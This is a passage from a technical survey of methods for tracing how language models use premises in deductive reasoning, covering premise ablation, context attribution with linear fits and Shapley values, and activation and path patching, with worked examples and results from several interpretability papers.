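Self-consistency does badly because it provides no way to tell which premise a stable step depends on, so the step is counted as depending on all of them. Consistent substitution's gain over comparing raw text is much smaller, and the 95% interval for its F1, 0.760 to 0.852, includes the raw-text score. Consistent substitution found 150 of the 183 gold dependencies and raised 39 false alarms, 36 of which Nakamura attributes to random variation between runs at temperature 0. About 12% of the pairs produced unparseable output. Counting those and the other unscored cases as failures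 lowers F1 from 0.806 to 0.703.

All 33 missed dependencies were on premises that introduce the individual, such as "Rex is a bunpus". Consistent substitution renames "bunpus" everywhere, so the premises become that Rex is a zqbunpus and that zqbunpuses are belnuses. The model still answers that Rex is a belnus. This conclusion can't change because it doesn't mention the renamed category. Nakamura documents this as a blind spot of the method.

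The same blind spot accounts for the paper's most striking figure. GPT-4o solved all 50 problems, but in 33 of them (66%) at least one step was insensitive to a premise that the step directly depends on in the gold tree. Nakamura calls this "right answer, wrong reasoning". But in all 33 problems the insensitivity concerned only premises that introduce an individual, so the figure isn't evidence that GPT-4o reasoned wrongly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored an F1 of 0.994 on the rules, yet it showed the same pattern in 49 of 50 problems because it almost always begins by restating the introductory fact and then follows the chain.

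The perfect recall on rules is also weaker evidence than it seems. Renaming "belnus" everywhere leaves the proof intact, so any model that reaches the right conclusion will state it with the new word, whatever route it took. Local substitution is a harder test because the changed rule no longer connects to the rest of the proof. But it also disrupts every later step, which lowered precision to about 0.60 until Nakamura added a filter. The filter discards a step's response to a premise if the step before had already responded to that premise, treating the later response as a knock-on effect. In the five-premise problem, changing P1 to "G is true" would alter both "B is true" and "C is true" in the written answer. The filter would keep the edge from P1 to B and drop any edge from P1 to C. If the model had read P1 directly when it wrote C, as the gather model does, the filter would drop a real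 edge. Some of the agreement with the gold tree therefore comes from assuming the tree's shape.

These figures replace those of an earlier workshop version, in which Nakamura found two errors. The program that edited the prompts had sometimes stacked several prefixes on one word, so a category appeared under different names in different premises. The scoring had matched the model's steps to the gold steps by number instead of by conclusion. After collecting all the outputs again, Nakamura withdrew the claim that F1 falls as proofs get longer. F1 is now 0.807, 0.820 and 0.794 for proofs of three, four and five steps. Nakamura also withdrew the claim that Claude Sonnet 4 responded to the edits with "meta-reasoning", pointing out gaps in the chain instead of completing it, because the faulty edits had created those gaps. In the workshop version, 14 problems (28%) were labelled "right answer,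 wrong reasoning", and two of them involved a rule. In the corrected data, no problem with that label involves a rule.

### Random ablations and a linear fit

Ablating premises one at a time takes one run per premise, which adds up when the prompt is a long document. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, proposed a cheaper method for what they call context attribution, finding the parts of a prompt that led a model to produce a statement. They separate this from finding the parts that support the statement. A model that misreads a sentence has used it, even though the sentence doesn't support what the model wrote. Their procedure runs as follows:

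1. Split the context into d sources, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random selection of them, each with probability one half, and record the probability p that the model assigns to its original response.
3. Convert p to log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, whereas p has to stay between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat this n times, then fit the linear model log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w1·v1 + … + wd·vd, where vi is 1 if source i stayed and 0 if it went.

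The weight wi is the score of source i. The fit uses Lasso, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sources, and it allows n to be smaller than d. In one example, 32 ablations were enough for a context of 98 sentences. On question answering and summarisation with two models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, 32 ablations matched or beat every simpler method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried. One of these, which added up each source's attention weights over all heads and layers, came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so how well attention reflects causal influence can depend on the model. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) instead learns one set of parameters for predicting the effects of ablations from attention, and can then score a new example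 without a new fit.

Deduction is a hard case for a linear model because premises work only in combination. Suppose the logit difference in the five-premise problem is +4 when P1, P2 and P3 are all present and −4 otherwise. If "true" and "false" are the only plausible answers, log(p / (1 − p)) equals the logit difference. Fitting the linear model to all 32 subsets, without the Lasso penalty, gives P1, P2 and P3 a weight of 2 each, P4 and P5 a weight of 0, and an intercept of −6. The weights identify the right premises, but the predictions are poor. The linear model predicts 0 for the full prompt, where the true value is +4, and −2 with only P1 removed, where the true value is −4.

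Longer proofs cause a worse problem. If a proof needs ten premises, randomly deleting half the prompt leaves all ten in place about once in 1,024 tries. Out of 32 ablations, most likely none would preserve the proof, so the model would answer "false" every time and there would be no variation in the answers to fit. Removing only a few premises per run would help but would require more runs.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, also warn that fitted models of this kind can fail when parts of the context interact. Their algorithm estimates the effect of deleting each token in a prompt, and the number of runs it needs depends on the required accuracy but not on the prompt's length. This guarantee holds only if the model's response is "stable", which roughly means that interactions among many tokens contribute little. The method also uses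 backpropagation through the model, so it lacks the main practical advantage of ablation.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) extends attribution to reasoning that a model writes out. The method splits the prompt and the written reasoning into units, deletes each unit in turn, and measures how the probability of every later unit changes. A linear fit then gives each pair of units a score, and the scores form a graph of dependencies among premises and steps. The number of runs grows linearly with the number of units. To evaluate the scores, Wei and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked units and measured how much the probability of the target fell, which is the same kind of effect that the method estimates. On GSM8K, their scores did up to 15% to 30% better, depending on the model, than Thought Anchors, another attribution method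 for written reasoning. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the two methods were within 4% of each other for all four models, and Thought Anchors was slightly ahead on one.

Written steps also add redundancy to a prompt. Once the model has written "B is true", it can derive C either from that sentence and P3 or from P1, P2 and P3. Deleting any one of P1, P2 and "B is true" may therefore leave "C is true" as likely as before. Wei and colleagues tried adding deletions of two units at a time, which produced only a small improvement. Their linear model has no term for a pair, so it could not have represented this pattern even with those deletions.

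Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace the prompt's influence on the answer through the model's written steps. They score how strongly each generated sentence depends on every earlier one, using any existing attribution method, then set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1. They multiply the scores along each path back to the prompt and add up the products. Across several models and datasets, this improved the faithfulness of the underlying methods by up to 40% on average. A premise's score partly depends on how many steps separate it from the conclusion. Suppose that "B is true" depends equally on P1 and P2, and "C is true" depends equally on "B is true" and P3. P3 then scores 0.5, while P1 and P2 score 0.25 each, although the answer needs all three. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as an abstraction,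 not as a description of the model's internal computation.

### A conclusion with two proofs

Now add two premises to the running example:

- P6: F is true.
- P7: F implies C.

C has two proofs, one from P1, P2 and P3 and the other from P6 and P7. Deleting any single premise leaves at least one proof intact, so a model that reasons correctly still answers "true". Testing the premises one at a time would therefore suggest that the answer depends on none of them. *PRover* points out that when a problem has several gold proofs, the critical sentences are those that appear in all of them. The two proofs of C share no premises, so this problem has no critical sentences.

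Yuan and colleagues tested four models on questions about long documents that repeated the evidence, such as a report that gives a number in a chart and again in the text. Between 76% and 94% of correct answers stayed correct when they masked the passage that the benchmark lists as the evidence, but only 20% to 53% did when they masked every copy. For 41% to 56% of the correct answers, masking the listed passage had no effect, while masking every copy made the answer wrong. Each model contributed only 25 to 32 questions, all chosen because the input contained copies, so these figures show how badly masking one passage can fail as a test, but not how often it fails.

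Joint ablation recovers the dependency. To flip the answer about C, a researcher has to remove at least one premise from each proof, for example P2 and P7 together. Of the 21 pairs among seven premises, six flip the answer, and none of the six includes P4 or P5. Twenty-four premises give 276 pairs, and a conclusion with three separate proofs requires testing triples, which number 2,024. In a formal problem, a logic program can list all the proofs first, so the researcher needs to test only the informative combinations. For ordinary documents, Yuan and colleagues had a vision-language model search for restatements of the same fact and masked everything it found. This closed 78% of the gap between masking the original passage and masking every annotated copy.

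Shapley values take account of all combinations. They come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a group among its members. Let v(S) be 1 if the model answers "true" when the prompt contains only the premises in S, and 0 otherwise. In the notation of *Additive Models Explained* (2025), lightly adapted, premise i receives

φ(i) = sum over all subsets S without i of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

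where n is the number of premises. The factorials make this equal to adding the premises to an empty prompt in a random order and asking how often the arrival of premise i turns the answer to "true".

P6 settles the answer when P7 is already there and the other proof is still incomplete. P7 comes before P6 in half of all orders. In a fifth of all orders, P6 comes after P7, P1, P2 and P3, when the other proof has already settled the answer, so P6's value is 1/2 − 1/5 = 0.3. By the same reasoning, P1's value is 1/3 − 1/5, or about 0.13.

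| Premise | Five premises: deleting it alone | Five premises: Shapley value | Seven premises: deleting it alone | Seven premises: Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, P2, P3 | flips the answer | 0.33 each | no change | 0.13 each |
| P4, P5 | no change | 0 | no change | 0 |
| P6, P7 | (absent) | (absent) | no change | 0.30 each |

All five useful premises now score above zero and the distractors score exactly zero. But the values don't show that the premises are replaceable. P1, at 0.33 in the smaller problem, is indispensable, while P6, at 0.30 in the larger one, can be removed without any effect. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves this with two identical components, either of which is sufficient alone. Each receives a Shapley value of one half. Reporting single ablations next to Shapley values shows which components are necessary.

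Cohen-Wang and colleagues' linear fit also detects both proofs, because its random deletions often remove parts of both at once. With the same ±4 logit differences and all 128 subsets, it gives 3.5 each to P6 and P7, 1.5 each to P1, P2 and P3, and 0 to the distractors. It predicts that deleting P6 alone would lower the logit difference by 3.5, but the true change is zero. Yuan and colleagues saw scores split in the same way on real documents. When a copy was present, the passage containing the answer received about a third of its usual score, and all the copies together received about as much as a single passage normally does.

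The exact Shapley value requires the model's answer on every subset of the premises, as *TokenShapley* (2025) notes, which takes 128 runs for seven premises and about 16.8 million for 24. For long prompts, sampling random orders of the premises takes fewer runs. With 200 orders, a value near 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.03, and 24 premises need about 4,800 runs. For seven premises, running every subset takes less computation than sampling. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) tested methods for selecting passages for a prompt and found that deleting one element at a time was a reasonable choice when computation was limited, but that Shapley values were better where accuracy mattered. *MaxShapley* (2025) reduces the computation further by having a language model judge once how well each source supports each point of the answer, then computing the Shapley values from those judgements. These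 values measure how well the sources support the answer rather than whether the model used them, so they can't replace ablation for finding what drove the answer.

Another approach looks for the combinations themselves. The correct answers to the seven-premise problem follow the formula

v = v1·v2·v3 + v6·v7 − v1·v2·v3·v6·v7

where each variable is 1 if its premise is present. The first two terms are the two proofs, and the third corrects for counting both when both are complete. *SPEX* (2025) searches for a small number of such interaction terms, written in a related mathematical form, without testing every combination. For a given number of terms, its cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, whereas exhaustive search for interactions among d inputs grows with the d-th power of that number. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), it was the first robust method of its kind to reach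 about 1,000 inputs.

Even the complete formula would not show which proof the model used on the full prompt. One model might always derive C from P6 and P7, and use P1, P2 and P3 only when P6 or P7 is missing. Another might run both proofs every time. Both models would give the same answers on all 128 subsets, so their Shapley values and interaction terms would also be the same.

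## Patching activations to find where a premise's influence is carried

Editing the prompt shows which premises an answer depends on, but not how their influence travels through the model. Activation patching can trace that route. For the five-premise problem, with "A is true" in the clean prompt and "A is false" in the corrupted one, the procedure is:

1. Cache: run the model on both prompts and save its internal states.
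2. Rerun: run it again on one of the two prompts.
3. Replace: at a chosen layer and position, overwrite the state with the one saved from the other prompt. Everything later in the model computes from the replaced state.
4. Measure: calculate the normalised effect on the logit difference.
5. Repeat for every layer and position of interest.

The state can be the whole residual stream at one position or something narrower, such as the output of one attention head. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream and then moving to smaller parts.

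Suppose the chain and gather models each have 12 layers. The chain model's three steps happen in layers 4, 7 and 10, and the gather model's heads are all in layer 10. The table shows the layers where patching the corrupted residual stream into the clean run at the layer's input flips the answer.

| Position patched | Chain model | Gather model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of P1 | layers 1 to 4 | layers 1 to 10 |
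| End of P2 | layers 5 to 7 | none |
| End of P3 | layers 8 to 10 | none |
| Answer position | layers 11 and 12 | layers 11 and 12 |

In the chain model, the influence of P1 moves through the text in steps, while in the gather model it goes directly to the end. Some of this pattern would appear in any model. At the input to layer 1, the two runs differ only in the tokens of P1, so swapping those states has the same effect as swapping the prompts. After the last layer, the model computes its answer from the answer position alone. The evidence about the route therefore comes from the layers and positions in between.

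Patching positions before the changed word is uninformative too. No head can attend to later tokens, so the states at these earlier positions are identical in both runs.

### Breaking an answer and restoring it

The table uses what Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, in which the researcher puts a corrupted state into the clean run and checks whether the answer changes. This tests whether the clean state is necessary for the answer. Denoising puts a clean state into the corrupted run and tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer.

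The two directions can disagree when the corrupted prompt changes more than one premise. If it changes P1 to "A is false" and P2 to "G implies B", the gather model is an AND case because it needs both premises. The OR case uses a model that runs both proofs in the seven-premise problem and answers "true" if either succeeds, with a corrupted prompt that changes P1 to "A is false" and P6 to "F is false". The denoising effect here is the share of the logit difference that the patch restores.

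| Case | Clean or corrupted state swapped | Noising effect | Denoising effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | P1 alone, or P2 alone | 1 | 0 |
| AND | P1 and P2 together | 1 | 1 |
| OR | P1 alone, or P6 alone | 0 | 1 |
| OR | P1 and P6 together | 1 | 1 |

Noising identifies both premises in the AND case but neither in the OR case, where it fails for the same reason as deleting one premise at a time. Denoising identifies both in the OR case but neither in the AND case. Heimersheim and Nanda expect AND structures where one head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures where heads duplicate each other's work.

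Denoising a late state also restores the results of earlier steps. In the chain model, a clean state at the end of P3 in layer 9 brings back the answer "true" although every earlier state stays corrupted, because "C is true" is already written there. So a successful patch does not show that the model has no other route to the answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises researchers for calling such a result "the mechanism", which implies that the component is necessary and unique, and recommends testing both directions as a practical step towards closing the gap between result and claim. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a higher bar, under which patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement circuit should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to new prompts. It also recommends patching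 unrelated states as a control.

### What to put in place of a state

Taking the replacement from a matched prompt is called resampling, and there are other options. Each removes something different from the state at P1.

| Replacement | What it removes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Everything, including the fact that there is a sentence about A | The model may never meet such a state in normal use |
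| Mean over many prompts | Whatever varies between those prompts | The average may not match any real prompt |
| State from the corrupted prompt | Only what the edit changed, here A's truth value | Components that ignore the edit show no effect |

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer states from a corrupted prompt, and consider the mean activation slightly more principled than zeros because zero has no special meaning for an activation. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, classes zero ablation as outside the model's normal distribution by construction. The choice of replacement also changes the size of the measured effect. If A is true in half of the prompts used to compute the mean, replacing P1's state with that mean might leave the logit difference near 0. The effect would then be about 0.5, compared with 1 for the corrupted state.

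Another way to corrupt the prompt is to add random noise to the vectors of its key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the words. One of their tests used GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". An earlier study had identified the heads that do this, including one in the first layer that detects that "John" has appeared before. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", their measurements suggested that this head harmed the model's performance, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. Replacing the name did not produce this result. On factual questions, noise gave a peak in the feedforward blocks of GPT-2 XL two to five times as high as word replacement did. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, though, word replacement gave the sharper peak. They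 recommend word replacement because it produces a prompt the model could plausibly receive.

Their comparison also shows that patching heads one at a time can miss relevant heads. Three heads in this circuit copy the right name to the output, but with the logit difference as the measure, this method detected only one of them, whichever way the prompt was corrupted.

### Thirteen heads for one deduction step

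*A Implies B* applies these methods to a problem with two rules and three facts. In one instance the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", the facts are that A is true, B is false and D is true, and the model must give the truth value of C. After a few worked examples, the model writes a short proof, here "A is true. A or B implies C; C True." The researchers examined the model just before it writes the first word of the proof, when it must already have found the relevant rule and a fact that satisfies it. When the models failed on "or" rules, the first word was always wrong.

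They studied Gemma-2-9B (about 83% correct) and Mistral-7B (about 70%) on problems with "or" rules, and Gemma-2-27B (86%) on problems with both "and" and "or". The corrupted prompt asked about E instead of C, which changed the right first word from "A" to "D". They patched states from the corrupted run into the normal run and measured the logit difference between the two words. In Gemma-2-9B, only a few attention heads had a large effect. The feedforward blocks had little effect, apart from the first.

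The researchers patched each head's parts separately to find out what the head does. A head sets its attention weight a(i,j) by comparing a query vector from the reading position i with a key vector from position j, and then copies a value vector from j. If patching the query changes the answer, the question affects where the head reads. If only the value matters, the head reads from the same place in both runs, but the content there differs. Gemma-2-9B's important heads fell into four families. The last column gives the attention of one representative head, leaving out the worked examples.

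| Family | Number of heads | Part that matters | Where the head reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 4 | Query | From the queried variable to the conclusion of its rule (over 85%) |
| Rule-moving | 3 | Value | From the last position to the queried variable (about 50%) |
| Fact-processing | 4 | Query | From the last position to the relevant fact (about 60%) |
| Decision | 2 | Query | From the last position to the correct first word (about 80%) |

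The model works back from the question to the rule, then to the facts, and then to the answer. Results from two other prompt edits supported these roles. Swapping the order of the two rules leaves the answer unchanged but should misdirect any head that locates a rule. When the researchers copied only the keys of the rules section from the swapped prompt, the rule-locating heads had the largest effect. Swapping the truth values of A and B changes the first word of the answer from "A" to "B", and for this edit the fact-processing heads had the largest effect.

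The researchers then tested the whole circuit. They let its 13 heads run normally and froze all the other attention heads to their corrupted state, from the queried variable onwards. They then repeated the test with one family frozen as well. In the table, 1 is the normal logit difference and −1 is an equally strong preference for the wrong word.

| Heads left to run normally | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
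|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Whole circuit | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Circuit without rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| Circuit without rule-moving heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| Circuit without fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| Circuit without decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

In Gemma-2-9B, the 13 heads recover 94% of the logit difference, and freezing any one family removes most of that recovery. Without the rule-locating or decision heads, the model answers the wrong question with full confidence, whereas without the fact-processing heads it can barely choose an answer. The two prompts are identical up to the queried variable, so the circuit covers only the computation that responds to a change of question and leaves out how the model encodes the rules and facts. *A Implies B* acknowledges this limit and describes sufficiency testing for reasoning circuits as a major open problem.

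Mistral-7B's heads share keys and values in groups of four, and patching one head may have little effect if the others in its group do something similar. Patching whole groups revealed two rule-locating heads in layer 9 that had seemed minor when patched individually.

### Reasoning that starts after the question

*A Implies B* describes the models as "lazy" because the circuit activates mainly after they have read the question. Patching between prompts that differ only in the question would give this result regardless, since every state before the question is the same in both runs. Changing the facts gives better evidence. In Gemma-2-9B, the keys in the facts section that carried truth values to the answer belonged to heads in layers 23 to 28, which fits the model using the facts late. Because the rules come before the facts in the prompt, the rules' tokens can't contain a conclusion that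 depends on a fact, though the facts' tokens could.

Each answer in this problem needs only one rule, so there is no intermediate conclusion to look for. In the circuit, as in the gather model, heads at the last position read the facts directly. However, a model could do this when one rule is enough and still form B on the way to C in the five-premise problem. *A Implies B* leaves longer chains to future work.

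The researchers found the same four families in Gemma-2-27B, but several of its fact-processing heads affect the output directly, whereas in the 9B model they act mostly through the decision heads. The larger model also has heads that attend to the words "and" and "or", and two of these, in layer 23, strongly influenced the decision heads. Changing "or" to "and" when one fact is true and the other false changes which fact the proof should cite. Limited computing power made this analysis less thorough than the other two.

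For comparison, the researchers trained small transformers from scratch on longer versions of the problem. The smallest to reach 100% accuracy had three layers with three heads each and no feedforward blocks. When the question concerned the chain of simple implications, a linear probe after two layers could read the right first word at the queried variable with over 97% accuracy. The third layer then copied that word to the answer position. When the question concerned the chain with "and" or "or", the first two layers produced a partial answer and the third layer completed it.

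*A Implies B* also reports a direction in the second layer's output that switches the small model between these two procedures. Subtracting this direction on 500 questions about the simple chain made the model start its proof with the correct first word for the other chain. Adding it on questions about the other chain changed where the third layer read from, but on more than 90% of the prompts the model did not produce the right word for the simple chain. The small model therefore merges steps that the pretrained models seem to divide among separate heads. The paper also says that the small model isn't lazy, but the partial answer it cites is at the queried variable, which is already part of the question.

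### Effects at the end of each clause

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of problems, with 11 kinds of logical rule. A typical prompt states that A is true and B is false, defines C as "not A or not B", and asks for C. Changing B to true changes the answer from true to false. They patched clean residual streams into the corrupted run in two Qwen3 models (8B and 14B), Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose relative to the wrong one.

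In Qwen3-8B, with the facts first, the effects were concentrated on a few tokens: the truth values of the facts in early layers, the last token of the expression in middle layers, and the last token of the question in late layers. Variable names and operators had effects near zero. The early and late results largely follow from the method, since the runs initially differ only at the changed fact and the model predicts the answer at the last token. The middle result is more informative because it means the facts' influence has by then reached the end of the expression, much as P1's influence reaches the end of P2 in the chain model.

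When the expression came before the facts, patching its tokens had no effect. Chen and colleagues point out that this is true by construction, because the expression comes before the only truth value that differs between the two prompts. The result is therefore not evidence that the model ignores the expression. Testing whether it does would require a corrupted prompt with a different expression.

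Their two-hop problems do have an intermediate conclusion. The prompt defines one variable from the facts, and the question combines that variable with another fact. The same clause-ending tokens mattered in all four models, but the facts kept a larger effect in late layers than they had in one-hop problems. Chen and colleagues call this "fact retrospection". It grew with difficulty (average correlation 0.449 over eight combinations of model and prompt order). A late effect at the facts could mean that the model skips the intermediate variable and goes back to the facts, as the gather model would, or that it computes the intermediate variable and also rereads the facts.

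Chen and colleagues then looked for heads that carry out these steps. They replaced each head's output with its mean, ranked the heads by how much this reduced support for the right answer, and sorted the most important into three roles by their attention patterns. Splitting heads attend to commas, transmission heads collect information at the end of a clause, and fact-retrieval heads read truth values from later positions. In Qwen3-8B, 370 of 1,152 heads received a role, so the roles were spread across far more heads than the 13 in Gemma-2-9B.

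They tested the roles by replacing the top heads of each with their mean outputs. These are the changes in the probability difference for Qwen3-14B with the facts first:

| Heads replaced | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-retrieval | −0.24 | −0.37 | −0.58 | −0.74 |
| Transmission | −0.34 | −0.43 | −0.51 | −0.72 |
| Splitting | −0.09 | −0.14 | −0.21 | −0.39 |
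| Top heads from all three roles | −0.39 | −0.53 | −0.62 | −0.81 |
| Random heads without a role | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.04 |

The random heads are a weak control. Chen and colleagues had selected the heads with roles because removing them hurt the model, so heads from outside that pool were likely to matter less even if the role labels were meaningless. Comparing the roles with each other is more informative. Splitting heads consistently matter least, but the table doesn't support the paper's claim that fact-retrieval heads matter at least as much as transmission heads at every size, because transmission heads matter more at 8 and 16 heads.

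The results were less clear in the other model families. In Llama, replacing eight heads of any role lowered accuracy to about the same floor, so the test couldn't separate the roles. Mistral's accuracy fell sharply even when the replaced heads were chosen at random. Patching had the strongest effects at the facts in Qwen3, while in Llama the influence passed to the question's tokens earliest.

Some of this may reflect how well the models could do the task. Chen and colleagues kept only problems that a model answered correctly on both the clean and the corrupted prompt. With the facts first, this was about 75% of the problems for the Qwen3 models but only 38% for Llama and 35% for Mistral. A model guessing "true" or "false" independently on each prompt would get both right 25% of the time, so Llama and Mistral could have guessed the answers to many of their kept problems, leaving no deduction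 to trace.

### Patching written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, a premise's influence may pass through many generated tokens. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) patched head outputs from all of these tokens, using a half-billion-parameter model and 32 arithmetic word problems. In the clean run, a worked example prompted the model to reason step by step, and in the corrupted run the example gave only an answer. They took each head's output at each reasoning token from the clean run and inserted it into the corrupted run where the model was about to state its answer.

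Patching one head at a time had little effect. Patching a selected set together moved the output substantially towards that of the clean run, while patching in random activations did not. When Dura and colleagues set the outputs of one such set of heads to zero throughout the reasoning, accuracy fell from 65.63% to 0%, compared with 37.50% when they zeroed randomly chosen heads. Some of these failures came from the model omitting the phrase that introduces its answer or copying from the worked example, so the drop doesn't only reflect failed reasoning.

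The study bears only indirectly on premise use, because both runs have the same premises. The effects show where the signal from having reasoned is carried, not where a particular number in the problem is. Activations from a different problem also moved the output towards the clean run, though less strongly, so part of the signal cannot depend on the premises of the problem being solved. Testing a premise would require two runs with reasoning that differ in one number.

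### What a patched state leaves open

A large effect at one position shows that the state there matters, but not which premises went into it or which later step read it. In a third imaginary model for the five-premise problem, the relay model, a layer 4 head at the end of P2 copies "A is true" from P1, but the model doesn't apply the rule. In layer 7, a head at the end of P3 reads both "A is true" and "A implies B" from the end of P2, and the feedforward block combines them with P3 to write "C is true" without the model ever forming B.

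Patching single positions gives the same map for the relay model as for the chain model. In both, the effect of changing P1 moves from P1 to the end of P2, then to the end of P3 and then to the answer position, at the same layers. Changing P2 to "G implies B" or P3 to "G implies C" does not distinguish the models either. The end of P2 affects the answer up to layer 7 in both models, but it holds a conclusion in the chain model and two unconnected premises in the relay model.

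Which component reads a state is just as uncertain. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two cases. In one, a component affects the output only through a second component. In the other, it affects the output directly, and the second component merely strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching whole components gives the same result in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change what one component receives from another without changing the sender's other effects, as path patching does.

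## Testing one dependency at a time with path patching and attention blocking

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching while tracing how GPT-2 small completes sentences about John and Mary, the task on which Zhang and Nanda later compared ways of corrupting a prompt. The sender is an attention head. The receiver is one of the three inputs of a later head (query, key or value), or the final residual stream from which the model computes its answer. The procedure takes four runs of the model:

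1. Run the clean prompt and save every head's output.
2. Do the same for the corrupted prompt.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output swapped for its corrupted version and every other head frozen at its clean output. Record what the receiver takes in.
4. Run the clean prompt once more with the sender restored, and overwrite only the receiver's input with the recorded one. Everything after the receiver computes as usual, and the change in the logit difference is the effect of the path.

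Without the freezing in step 3, the sender could alter a third head's output, and that change would also reach the receiver. Wang and colleagues let the feedforward blocks recompute, so a direct path in their sense can pass through feedforward blocks but not through other heads.

They worked backwards from the answer, first using the final residual stream as the receiver to find the three name-copying heads. They then used the queries of those heads as the receiver and found four earlier heads that steer the name-copying heads away from the wrong name. Choosing the receiver can distinguish heads that act through a particular later component from heads that bypass it, which patching a whole head cannot do. In Gemma-2-27B, for example, some fact-processing heads affect the output without going through the decision heads.

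### Turning a premise edge into paths

The edge from P1 to B connects two statements, but path patching needs a sender and a receiver inside the model. The tokens of P1 are the sender. The receiver is wherever the model forms B, which can't be determined from the prompt. Activation patching can suggest a candidate, which for the chain model is the end of P2. Without activation patching results, a researcher can try each later position in turn.

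Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, define an edge between two positions without selecting particular heads. To corrupt the edge from position X to position Y, they replace the keys and values that X supplies to Y with those from a corrupted prompt, in every layer and head at once. Other positions still receive the clean keys and values from X. Corrupting the edge from P1 to the last token of P2 gives that token "A is false" while the rest of the prompt still receives "A is true".

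The idealised chain and gather models gave effects of exactly 0 or 1. This example uses illustrative numbers that are a little messier, as measurements from a trained model would be. The logit difference is still +4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one.

| Where the model reads "A is false" | Chain model: LD (effect) | Gather model: LD (effect) |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end of P2 | −3.2 (0.9) | +3.6 (0.05) |
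| Only at the answer position | +3.6 (0.05) | −3.2 (0.9) |
| Everywhere | −4 (1) | −4 (1) |

If an edge counts as causal when its effect exceeds 0.5, P1 feeds B in the chain model and feeds C directly in the gather model. Suppose that the tests of P2 and P3, each with its own corrupted prompt, come out as clearly. The two causal trees are then:

```
Chain model               Gather model

P1 --+                    P1 --+
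     +--> B --+                |
P2 --+        +--> C      P2 --+--> C
              |                |
P3 -----------+           P3 --+
```

Any threshold between 0.05 and 0.9 would give the same trees. The choice would matter if the two effects were, say, 0.55 and 0.4, because a threshold of 0.5 would keep one route and drop another with nearly as large an effect. An effect of 0.05 may be a weak second route or noise. Repeating the test on many problems with different variable names would help tell which.

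Testing P2 takes more care than testing P1. In both models, the last token of P2 may collect the wording of the rule from the words before it, so corrupting that path flips the answer in both. The models differ in which position attends to the end of P2 next, so the two receivers to compare are the end of P3 for the chain model and the answer position for the gather model.

The relay model, which passes "A is true" along without ever forming B, is harder to detect. Its influence travels between the same positions as the chain model's, so tests between positions give the same results for both, and a researcher would draw the chain model's tree for a model that has no B. To tell the two apart, the researcher has to split the state at the end of P2 by the component that wrote each part. The layer 4 head copied "A is true" there in both models, but the layer 4 feedforward block added "B is true"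 only in the chain model. Corrupting just the head's contribution to the layer 7 reader, while holding the feedforward block's output clean, should flip the answer in the relay model and leave it unchanged in the chain model. The original procedure would miss this difference because it lets the feedforward block recompute from the corrupted head, which changes both contributions together.

### Testing a whole set of paths

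Path patching, like deleting one premise at a time, has trouble with duplicate routes. When Wang and colleagues disabled the three heads that copy the name, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads copied it instead. Freezing stops such compensation between the sender and the receiver, but everything after the receiver still recomputes and can make up for the loss.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, turn the test around. A researcher names a set of paths as important, and the experiment feeds corrupted input to all the others. This requires a separate copy of the input for each path. Take a network with two layers, f0 and f1, each of which adds its output to a running sum:

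output = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path from input to output. Numbering the copies gives

output = f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0

and setting only x3 to the corrupted input disturbs only the path that runs through both layers. The score is the proportion explained, which is 1 minus the average change in the output under the hypothesis divided by the average change when every path is corrupted. To test the chain model's tree, a researcher would keep P1 clean only along the path from P1 to the end of P2, then to the end of P3 and on to the answer position, and feed "A is false" to every other path from P1. The tree passes if the logit difference stays near +4.

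Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this on induction heads, which continue a repeated phrase by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. In a two-layer transformer without feedforward blocks, the standard account of how these heads work explained 28.2% of their effect. Adding more paths in stages, including some that let the heads use a few more of the preceding tokens, raised this to 73.5%. An account can therefore name the right components but omit important paths between them.

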